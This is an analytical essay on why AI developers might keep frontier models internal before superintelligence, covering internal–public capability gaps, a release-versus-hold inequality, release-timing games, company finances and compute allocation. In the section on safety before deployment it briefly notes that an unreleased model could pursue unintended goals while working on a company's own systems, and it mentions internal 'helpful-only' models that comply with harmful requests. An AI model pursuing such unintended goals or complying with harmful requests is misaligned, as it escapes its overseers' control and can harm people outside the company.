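# Incentives to Delay AI Deployment Before Superintelligence, and the Timing of AI's Visible Effects

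## What it means to deploy a model or hold it back

A company that has just trained an AI model has to decide who may use it. It can sell access to anyone, share the model with a few partners, or keep it for its own staff. Some delay before sale is normal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies for testing and refinement before the public could use them. Delay means something different once a model can do some of the work of building a better one, because the company can use it for that work before releasing it.

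A company whose newest model makes its own researchers much faster can sell the model or keep it for internal use. If the company sells it, it earns money, but any rival that pays gets the same help. If it keeps the model, it gives up that money, but its researchers may reach the next model first, and perhaps the one after that. The choice depends a lot on how close the company thinks it is to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field. A company that expects to get there in two years may not care much about this year's sales, while one that expects to need twenty more years of funding has to care about them.

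Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models (those at or near the highest capability any developer has reached) and use them only in-house. Mills (2026) reported the debate in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Safety was the staff's main concern, and some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Mills also reported that the companies' unreleased models are far more powerful than their public ones but have not reached superintelligence.

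### Why the feedback loop matters

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI, such as writing training code, running experiments, generating data, and checking results. If the better model then does the same work on its own successor, the result is a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, describes the loop this way: staff at a company start using a model that can do AI research on its own, they build a more capable model with its help, and the company puts that model to work internally, which starts the loop again. In the essay's version, the company also releases the new model to the public, but the loop would continue without any customers.

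An unreleased AI model can start work on its successor as soon as staff have access to it. An unsold car does nothing to help design next year's car, so the carmaker wants to sell it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagined a company going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They suggested that income from selling access might soon look small compared with the value of that extra research capacity.

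The comparison with ordinary products fails for safety too. Crash tests and drug trials come before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the evaluation group METR, points out that a powerful model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's own systems.

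It is hard to tell how strong the loop is today. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that its models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help, rather than 2 times. The twofold estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

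Anthropic reported that its staff had on average become four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not put on general sale. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes issue with the figure because nobody has said exactly what it measures. One straightforward reading is that Anthropic gains as much from the model as it would if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. A survey of staff impressions can't establish a claim that strong. Even if it were true, research would not necessarily progress four times as fast, since researchers also wait for experiments to run.

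### Forms of access

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Researchers disagree about whether publicly available models should count. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model, public or not, that the company uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as AI R&D, generating training data, or evaluating other models. The broader definition fits the present better, because a model may still do a company's most consequential internal work after its public release, when the narrower definition would exclude it.

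Internal use gives the developer faster research and a good deal of secrecy. Outsiders don't benefit directly, although they carry some of the risk. Staff may also be using a different model from the one customers eventually see. Stix and colleagues give the example of "helpful-only" models, which companies use in research but do not sell. These models comply with every request, including harmful ones.

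In a limited release, the developer gives access to a chosen set of outside partners. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because it judged the increase in capabilities too large for general availability, and it gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Such partners can find and fix holes in their software before attackers can buy a comparable tool. The developer learns how the model behaves when others use it, while keeping it away from most rivals. Everyone else has to rely on what the developer and its partners choose to publish for information about the model.

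Public release means that any customer can use the model through a product such as a chatbot, through a programming interface that connects the customer's software to the developer's machines, or by downloading the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer earns revenue and sees the model used in far more ways than its own staff could try. Outsiders gain access to the model's capabilities and can test directly what it can do. If something goes wrong, the developer can shut off an interface it runs, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

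A company can also choose a middle course between public release and no release by selling a weaker version of a model, one that keeps most of its abilities but not those the company considers dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is the model without the safeguards, while Fable 5 has classifiers, which are programs that detect requests of a given kind. When the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far ahead of both.

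A developer can also sell a smaller model trained on the outputs of its best one. This technique, called distillation, is a cheap way to copy some of the larger model's ability. The smaller model costs less to run, so it may be the better product anyway. But a customer who has only used the smaller model can't tell how good the larger one is.

### Three separate decisions

When people say a company is "holding back" its AI, they often mix up whether it builds products at all, when it releases a particular model, and how much computing capacity it gives to customers. A company can hold back in one of these ways but not the others.

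Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a company that decided against releasing products along the way. Its founders announced in 2024 that it would be a "straight-shot" lab whose only product would be a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds before then would very likely stay inside the company, including any that other people might already call human-level. Such a company has no customers waiting for a release, but it has to rely on investors' money until it reaches its goal.

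Anthropic and OpenAI sell products, so they decide with each new model whether to deploy it or hold it back. They can hold one model back for a month and the next for a year, or release a model to partners first and the public later. Older models stay on sale while the company holds back a new one, so it can have growing revenue and a secret model at the same time.

The third matter is compute, or computing capacity, which the industry often counts in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Running a trained model, for customers or for staff, is called inference, and it uses chips that could otherwise train new models or run experiments. A company could release its best model the day it finishes training but give customers only a tenth of its chips. Customers would then face high prices or tight usage limits, and most of the model's work would still happen inside the company.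 Another company could keep its best model to itself for a year while spending most of its chips on serving an older model to customers. Judged by release dates, the second company holds back more, but it gives customers a far larger share of its capacity. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues treat a shift of compute and staff towards internal use, which release dates would not show, as a sign of how fast a company is automating its research.

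### The internal–public gap

The internal–public gap is how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the best public one. It can be measured in calendar time or in capability, for example as points on an index that combines many tests.

The capability gap between a company's internal models and its public ones can grow even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose the company's models gain one point a month on some index and the public always gets them four months late. The gap is then four points. If progress speeds up to two points a month and the release schedule stays the same, the gap doubles to eight points, without anyone deciding to be more secretive. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects faster progress to widen the gap in this way, and suspects that the delay will grow as well.

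The length of a delay in calendar time depends on when the count starts. It can start at the end of training, on the first day anyone inside the company used the model, or on the day most employees had access. METR used the last of these for the internal models in its chart of Anthropic's progress. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an early version of Mythos went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Counting from wider staff access instead would give a shorter delay for the same model.

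The delay of one model is also different from the gap between the best internal and public models on a given day. Suppose staff get new models in January and July, and the public gets them in May and November. Each model is delayed by four months. In June there is no gap, because the public already has the best internal model, but in August the company is a whole model ahead. A single day's gap can therefore mislead in either direction, so it is better to average over time. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* does this with METR's chart and finds an average gap of about five index points over seven months of 2026.

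A single number also hides differences between fields. Because Fable 5 routes cybersecurity tasks to an older model, what the public could use was much further behind Mythos 5 in cybersecurity than in ordinary writing or analysis, where the safeguards are rarely triggered. An index made up mostly of tasks with clear right answers may also be a poor measure of performance on messier work.

### How developers have released models so far

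Developers held models back long before models could do useful research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), but declined to release it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. Some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, but MIT Technology Review reported that others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

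In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It would release larger and larger versions of the model and check the effects after each one, while outside partners studied the unreleased ones. The smallest version had 124 million parameters. A 355-million version followed in May, a 774-million one in August, and the full model in November.

The delay did not keep the technology scarce for long. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI had expected some replication, but it wanted to limit who could do it at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. When the full model came out, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, although one of its partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. It's hard to say how much misuse the delay prevented,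 because the model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing.

GPT-4 is closer to the present case, since OpenAI had a business to run and a much better model than the public had. Training ended in August 2022, and the model launched about seven months later, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. One reason was "acceleration risk", the fear that a launch would set off a race in which companies lowered their safety standards and powerful AI arrived sooner. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how to reduce this risk, and they predicted that quieter publicity and another six months of delay would both help. OpenAI launched without the extra delay. It described the release as a balance between reducing risk,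 enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

That last aim is part of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that the developer can learn from real use and society has time to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the best preparation for the next system is experience with the current one. OpenAI had previously expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from releasing weaker systems, and caution would mean treating each one as more dangerous than it looked. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and put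 regulation in place.

OpenAI tells the history of GPT-2 to fit this change of mind. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the old worry about releasing the model "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes part of this account, saying that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). The record from 2019 mostly supports him. OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months and studied the effects along the way, though it settled on the staged plan only in May, after the first announcement.

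The doctrine is weak on internal models, because progress can be smooth inside a company and still reach the public in large jumps if the company skips releases or waits a long time between them. The gradual experience that OpenAI describes therefore depends on the release schedule as much as on the technology. OpenAI also wrote, in the same statement on safety, that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed but not the AI itself. In the second case, a company could sell a drug or a piece of software that its best model had designed without any customer ever using the model.

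## What a developer gains and loses by releasing a model

A developer that sells a new model earns revenue, can raise money and hire more easily, and learns how the model behaves with millions of users. But the developer may become less likely to reach superintelligence first, because the release helps rivals and serving customers uses chips that researchers want. Some customers may also use the model to cause harm.

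### The choice as an inequality

A developer that weighs all of this in money should release the model now if

R + F + U > Δp × V + H

Here R is the extra profit from release, F is the value of easier fundraising and hiring, and U is the value of user feedback. V is the value to the developer of being first to superintelligence, and Δp is how much release lowers its chance of being first, in percentage points. H is the expected harm, to the extent that the developer counts it.

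Each term measures the difference between releasing the model and holding it back. R is smaller than the new model's total profit, because a developer that holds the model back keeps selling its older models. H covers only the harm that release adds, because a model can also do damage while the company uses it internally.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R, F and U add up to $20 billion, H is zero, and V is $2 trillion. If release would lower the developer's chance of being first by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 2% of $2 trillion, or $40 billion. That is more than $20 billion, so the developer holds the model. If release would lower the chance by only 0.5 points, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the developer releases the model. The break-even point is a drop of 1 percentage point.

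Nobody can measure Δp finely enough to tell 0.5 points from 2. A company can forecast its sales and check the forecast within months, but there are no past races to superintelligence from which to estimate Δp. Two executives who agree on the sales forecast can therefore disagree about whether to release a model, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

V is also a guess. For scale, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* cites reports that Anthropic would aim for a $2 trillion valuation when it listed its shares. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all paid work would put V far higher. At $20 trillion, the break-even point drops to 0.1 percentage points. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless may raise V further by adding the damage it expects if one of them reaches superintelligence first.

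### How the expected date changes the result

Δp depends on how likely the developer thinks superintelligence is in the next few years, so two developers with the same model, customers and rivals can make different choices. Suppose release would lower a developer's chance of being first by 4 percentage points if anyone builds superintelligence in that period, and would have no effect otherwise. A developer that sees a 50% chance of superintelligence in that period has a Δp of 2 points and holds the model back. One that sees a 12.5% chance has a Δp of 0.5 points and releases it.

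The date also matters because money in the future is worth less than money now. The table uses the same invented numbers as above, with a Δp of 2 points and a $20 billion gain from release, and discounts V by 10% a year.

| Superintelligence expected in | V in today's money | Expected loss from release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.65 trillion | $33 billion | Hold |
| 5 years | $1.24 trillion | $25 billion | Hold |
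| 10 years | $0.77 trillion | $15 billion | Release |
| 20 years | $0.30 trillion | $6 billion | Release |

The break-even point is a little over seven years before superintelligence. If superintelligence is further away than that, releasing the model is the better choice. The table still overstates the benefit of holding, because it uses the same Δp for every date. With twenty years to go, rivals could catch up and fall behind again many times, so a few months' head start today would hardly affect who reaches superintelligence first.

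Withholding models also costs more the longer it lasts. Delaying one model costs the $20 billion, and a developer that wants to keep every new model to itself until superintelligence loses a similar amount on each one, for two years on one forecast and twenty on another.

### Why a larger prize can favour release

The inequality so far treats sales and the race as separate matters, but AI companies spend much of their income on the race. Revenue buys compute, and more compute raises the chance of being first. So Δp has two parts:

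Δp = a − b

where a is the chance the developer loses because release helps rivals and uses up chips, and b is the chance it gains because customers and investors pay for more compute.

If a is larger than b, release lowers the developer's chance of being first, so a larger V makes holding more attractive. If b is larger, Δp is negative and a larger V makes release more attractive. Suppose release lowers the developer's chance of being first by 1 percentage point through rivals and chips, but the revenue raises it by 1.5 points. The net gain of half a point is worth $10 billion if V is $2 trillion, and $100 billion if V is $20 trillion. In this case, a developer that cared only about being first would want to sell its model as soon as it could.

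But the same dollar can't count toward both R and b. If the developer spends all its extra revenue on compute, R is zero and the benefit appears only in b.

The size of b depends on what limits the developer's compute. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Even so, in an August analysis for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If chip factories and power supplies are the limit instead, another few billion dollars of revenue would not buy many more chips.

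Both can be true, since investors lend and invest so freely partly because they have seen the revenue. Delaying one model for three months might barely reduce Anthropic's compute, while giving up sales altogether could deprive it of most of its future supply. By this reasoning, b is small for a short delay and large for a long one.

Data centres take a long time to build, so revenue that arrives in the last year before superintelligence may come too late to buy much computing capacity, while releasing a model helps rivals immediately. A developer that reasons this way would sell freely while superintelligence looks far off and start holding models back as it gets close. It could reduce the delay by renting existing capacity or by signing contracts early, based on the revenue it expects.

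### Games in which competition makes firms release early

Economic models of release dates tend to raise the opposite worry, that firms release too soon. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes a game between two firms that each start work on a model on the same day. Each model improves quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a ceiling. Each firm picks a release date. The first to release gets more than half of the market and keeps that share, and both firms discount later income.

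A firm with no rival would wait until the growth rate of its model's value fell to the discount rate. If the discount rate is 10% a year and another year of work would add 15% to the model's value, the firm gains by waiting. Once growth has slowed to 10%, it should sell.

When two firms compete, waiting is risky. If both plan to release in June, either one can take the larger share of the market by releasing in May, which gives the other a reason to release in April. They keep moving the date earlier until the model would be so poor that a firm would do just as well to let its rival release first and release a much better model later.

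The effect can be large. In Qi's worked example, a model's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), where γ sets how fast it improves, and a lone firm releases at

t = (1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r)

where r is the discount rate. If γ is 1 and r is 10%, the lone firm waits about 2.4 years. With two firms, and 60% of the market for whoever is first, the first release comes after less than nine months. If the first firm gets 70%, it comes after less than five.

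Qi writes that both firms release at this early date, but that doesn't seem right under the paper's assumptions. Once one firm has taken the larger share, the other can no longer win it by releasing early and would earn more by waiting the full 2.4 years. The first release still comes far too early, which is the paper's main result.

The game leaves out every factor that favors holding in the inequality. In it, an unreleased model earns nothing and can't help build the next one, rivals learn nothing from a release, and the only prize is the market for the product. Qi also assumes that better models do less harm, down to zero for a perfect one. This fits a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but a model that is very good at breaking into computers may do more harm as it improves. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), whose work Qi reviews, include a grand prize. They treat the race to AGI as a contest in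 which every competitor pays and only the winner gets the prize, but in their model harm does not depend on the quality of what the firms release.

The two approaches disagree because they assume firms are competing for different things. Rivals push a firm to release early if the competition is mainly for market share, but can give it a reason to keep the model from everyone if the competition is mainly for superintelligence.

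The largest companies show signs of the market race. Qi recounts that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on key benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said that in September 2026 Anthropic was thinking of releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently asked the whole industry to slow down.

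The least realistic assumption in the game may be that the first firm keeps its share permanently. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, found that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, and that Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. If customers switch whenever something better comes out, the first firm gains less than Qi assumes, but an unreleased model also loses its commercial value quickly. A company that holds a model back for three months may miss most of the time when people would have paid extra for it.

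### What sales bring in

Sevilla and colleagues also estimated what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. Revenue from all its products was about $6 billion. Running the models cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, roughly all of which went to salaries, marketing and administration. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. So the model probably didn't earn back what it cost to develop, though some of that research will also help later models.

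If V is $2 trillion, a Δp of just 0.1 percentage points cancels out the $2 billion. R is less than $2 billion, because that figure includes sales of older models that OpenAI would have made anyway. If profit were the only reason to release, a company that believed superintelligence was near would have stopped selling new models by now.

Fundraising probably matters more. As Sevilla and colleagues point out, even a loss-making model shows progress, attracts customers and helps raise money for the next one. It also helps with hiring. OpenAI gave its staff about $6 billion in shares in 2025, and those shares are worth only what investors will pay for them.

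OpenAI needs its investors because it spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it spent $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but losses also widened, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

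More recently, OpenAI's sales growth has stopped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to $750 billion of computing infrastructure through 2030 and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion.

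In November OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That would cover about three months of spending at its 2026 rate. A company spending this fast has to raise money often, and it would be hard to tell investors that its best model is not for sale. If that news lowered the valuation by 2%, shareholders would lose $25 billion on paper, which is more than all the gains from release in the example above.

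Anthropic has more financial room to delay a release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its listing on 19 November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

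Anthropic could therefore pay for its compute for a while with no customers. The $131 billion would cover more than three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. If the compute bill kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last about 15 months, not counting salaries or any proceeds from the listing. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 might think that is long enough.

If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its new models to itself for years and superintelligence didn't arrive, it would have trouble paying for the data centres it has ordered. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and by the time of the company's listing, its prospectus showed $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, or over 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. OpenAI's commitments come to about 15 years of its current revenue. Both companies are counting on sales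 or investment to grow enormously.

### Investors and delayed models

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document a US company must file before it lists its shares. In it, the company warned investors that it may release some models late or not at all. As Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic decides case by case, and a team checks before every release whether the model could help cyberattackers. After this check, the company may delay the release, restrict access, or withhold the model from general use.

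Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Anthropic lost on both sides of the inequality, since it had no new model to sell or to use for research during that month.

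These delays are all motivated by danger, but the filing also gives shareholders a reason to accept holding a model back for research. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A shareholder who believes this might prefer that Anthropic reserve its best model for research for the first six months.

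Shareholders who disagreed with Anthropic's decision on whether to release a model could do little about it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

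This structure affects how much of H the company counts. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most of that harm would fall on people who own no shares, so a company concerned only with its own profits would ignore most of it. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to consider it, though the duty doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

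Sharma doubts that good rules are enough once a delay means missing a revenue target. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate, and Sharma asks what happens when others in the company object. He suggests that every board have its finance chief estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. As a rough estimate for Anthropic, if a new model would have raised third-quarter revenue by a fifth, a 90-day delay would have cost about $3.4 billion in sales. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank can survive that, but its share price might react more strongly, and so might the managers whose pay depends on it.

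Anthropic's recent history offers some evidence of how investors treat a developer that withholds a model. In April 2026 the company announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to list, but said it could pay off in the long run (*What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). Anthropic was worth around $380 billion at the time. Its last funding round before the listing valued it at $965 billion, according to Morningstar.

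The decision didn't scare investors away. It may have attracted some, because a model too powerful to sell is a good advertisement for the company that built it. If so, a developer can get part of F without a public release, by publishing test results or letting a few partners try the model. But Anthropic was selling other models the whole time, and its revenue was growing fast. Investors might be much less patient with a company that held back everything new for a year.

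OpenAI seems to be moving the other way. Ahead of a listing planned for 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote a memo that makes "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). With discounting, a dollar of sales this year counts for more than a dollar later, so delaying a release looks bad on this measure unless the delay soon leads to a much better product. The measure could include income from superintelligence, but a manager can't put that in a quarterly report and will find it easier to argue for a launch.

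### Safe Superintelligence and life without revenue

Safe Superintelligence, the "straight-shot" company with no products, is a test of whether a developer can fund itself with investors' money instead of sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), the company raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion and gave the company priority access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. The two companies said the deal would increase Safe Superintelligence's compute about tenfold.

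By late November 2026 Safe Superintelligence had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or research paper. A rumoured August launch did not happen. The company has made the variable *a* in the inequality as small as it can be. It has no public model for rivals to buy or copy and no customers to serve, so all of its chips can go to research.

The drawback is a small b. The company has raised roughly $8 billion in its whole history, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's listing raised about ten times that $8 billion. Capital can therefore replace revenue for a while, but investors have given far more of it to companies that also have customers.

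Few other founders could raise even $8 billion with nothing to show the public. Sutskever's reputation must have helped a lot, and Nvidia agreed to invest after seeing some of the company's private research. Hiring may be harder without a product or a rising share price, though the evidence is thin. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025 and failed, but it hired Gross away.

Whether $8 billion is enough depends on the research. If Sutskever has found a method that needs much less compute than everyone else's, the company may not need the revenue. If his method needs the same amount, the company will probably be late. FutureSearch expects it to have a frontier-class model around June 2030, too late to win a race that other developers expect to finish sooner.

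Sutskever has not ruled out an earlier release. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave two main reasons for one. The first was that superintelligence might take longer than expected. The inequality predicts an earlier release in that case, since a long wait makes the prize worth less today and the missing revenue harder to do without. The second was that people should get to see powerful AI at work in the world before something much stronger arrives. He added that even a straight shot would probably involve a "gradual release" (FutureSearch, 2026).

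Letting people see powerful AI mostly benefits the public, so a company deciding on profit alone would give that benefit little weight. A company could get some of the benefit, and some help with fundraising, without selling anything. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence a 60% chance of making something public by the end of 2028, and thinks the first step is more likely to be a paper or demonstration (30%) than a model customers can use over the internet (24%). A demonstration would show investors that the research works without giving rivals the model, although rivals might still learn which ideas are worth copying.

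## Dividing compute between customers and research

A developer that sells its best model still has to decide how many chips to run it on. Unlike Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic have to split their chips between customers and research, and each chip they use to serve customers slows their research a little.

### Why a chip can't do both jobs at once

To answer a customer's request, a chip has to hold the model's weights and a working record of the conversation in memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. The weights of a very large model take up 5 terabytes, and the records of about 440 conversations take up another 11. An experiment needs memory for the model it tests, so the chip would have to drop some of those conversations to run one.

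The chip can also do only a limited number of calculations a second, so serving customers leaves fewer for experiments. Two programs can share a chip, but then each gets only part of the chip's capacity. A company can also switch a chip between jobs, for example by running experiments at night when fewer customers are awake, but this doesn't help during busy hours.

Some research uses chips for inference, just as serving customers does. Researchers use inference when they ask an AI agent to fix code, and companies use it when their models write synthetic data, meaning text for training other models. A company could therefore run more inference than ever while serving fewer customers.

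Some chips are hard to move between serving customers and doing research. OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which Friar, in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes as part of a system built around the company's own workloads. It could run research agents but would probably be a poor choice for a large training run. Developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and notes that a developer may not be able to reassign those chips to research.

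### The rule for a fixed number of chips

Suppose a company has a million chips this year and can't get any more. It should move chips from customers to research as long as the marginal value of a chip (the value added by one more) is higher in research than in serving customers.

The marginal value usually falls as a use gets more chips. The first chips serve the customers who will pay the most, and later ones serve people who would barely pay at all. Researchers also tend to run their most promising experiments first. A simple way to write this is

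marginal value of serving customers = A / S

marginal value of research = B / E

where S is the number of chips serving customers, E is the number doing research, and A and B measure how much the company gains from each use. The two are equal when

S / (S + E) = A / (A + B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B are both $10 billion a year and the company starts with 700,000 chips serving customers and 300,000 doing research. One more chip is worth about $14,000 serving customers and $33,000 in research, so the company should move some chips to research. At 500,000 chips each, one more chip is worth $20,000 in either use, and the company can't gain by moving another.

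Suppose the company's models get much better at research, or the company decides superintelligence is closer, and B triples to $30 billion. Customers' share of the chips falls from half to a quarter. If B rises to $90 billion, their share falls to a tenth.

Customers can get more chips even when their share shrinks. If B triples while the company's stock grows from one million chips to four million, customers' share falls from half to a quarter, but the number of chips they get doubles from 500,000 to one million.

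The weight on customers can rise too. OpenAI's focus on revenue ahead of its planned listing, for example, amounts to a larger A.

With this formula, customers always get some chips, because the first few are worth a huge amount in either use. This won't be true of every company. If even the last chip added to research is worth more there than the best-paying customer would pay for it, the company should serve no customers.

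### When revenue buys next year's chips

The rule above leaves out the money that customers pay, which can buy chips for research later.

Suppose a company has a million chips this year and a million next year, all paid for by investors. It wants to do as much research as possible over the two years, measured in chip-years (one chip working for one year). Next year it will use all its chips for research. This year it can either do the same or use half of them to serve customers, then spend the revenue, after other costs, on renting extra chips next year.

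| Extra chips next year for each chip serving customers this year | Research if all chips do research this year | Research if half serve customers this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 million chip-years | 1.75 million |
| 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 2 million | 3 million |

Serving customers this year lets a company do more research in total if each chip earns enough to rent more than one chip next year. Suppose each earns enough to rent two. A company that uses half its chips for customers this year, and all its chips for research next year, does half as much research this year but 25% more over the two years than if it had only done research.

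This treats research next year as equal to research now, which a company in a race might not accept. Let g be the number of extra chips from the table, and w the value of a chip-year of research next year compared with one this year. The company should serve more customers as long as

g × w > 1

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody reaches superintelligence by the end of this year, which would make next year's research worthless. Then w is 0.7. If g is 2, the product of w and g is 1.4, so the company should give more chips to customers. If the chance is 60% instead, w is 0.4 and the product is 0.8, so the company should give those chips to research. A company would also use a lower w if it expected this year's research to speed up next year's.

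As the company serves more people, g falls, because each new customer pays less than the last. The company should stop adding customers when g × w falls to 1. This is the earlier rule with next year's chips counted among the benefits.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that g can be well above 1. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If a third of that compute served customers, which is probably a little high, each dollar spent on it brought in about $6. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and cloud partners out of that $6, but about $5 is left after paying for the compute that served customers.

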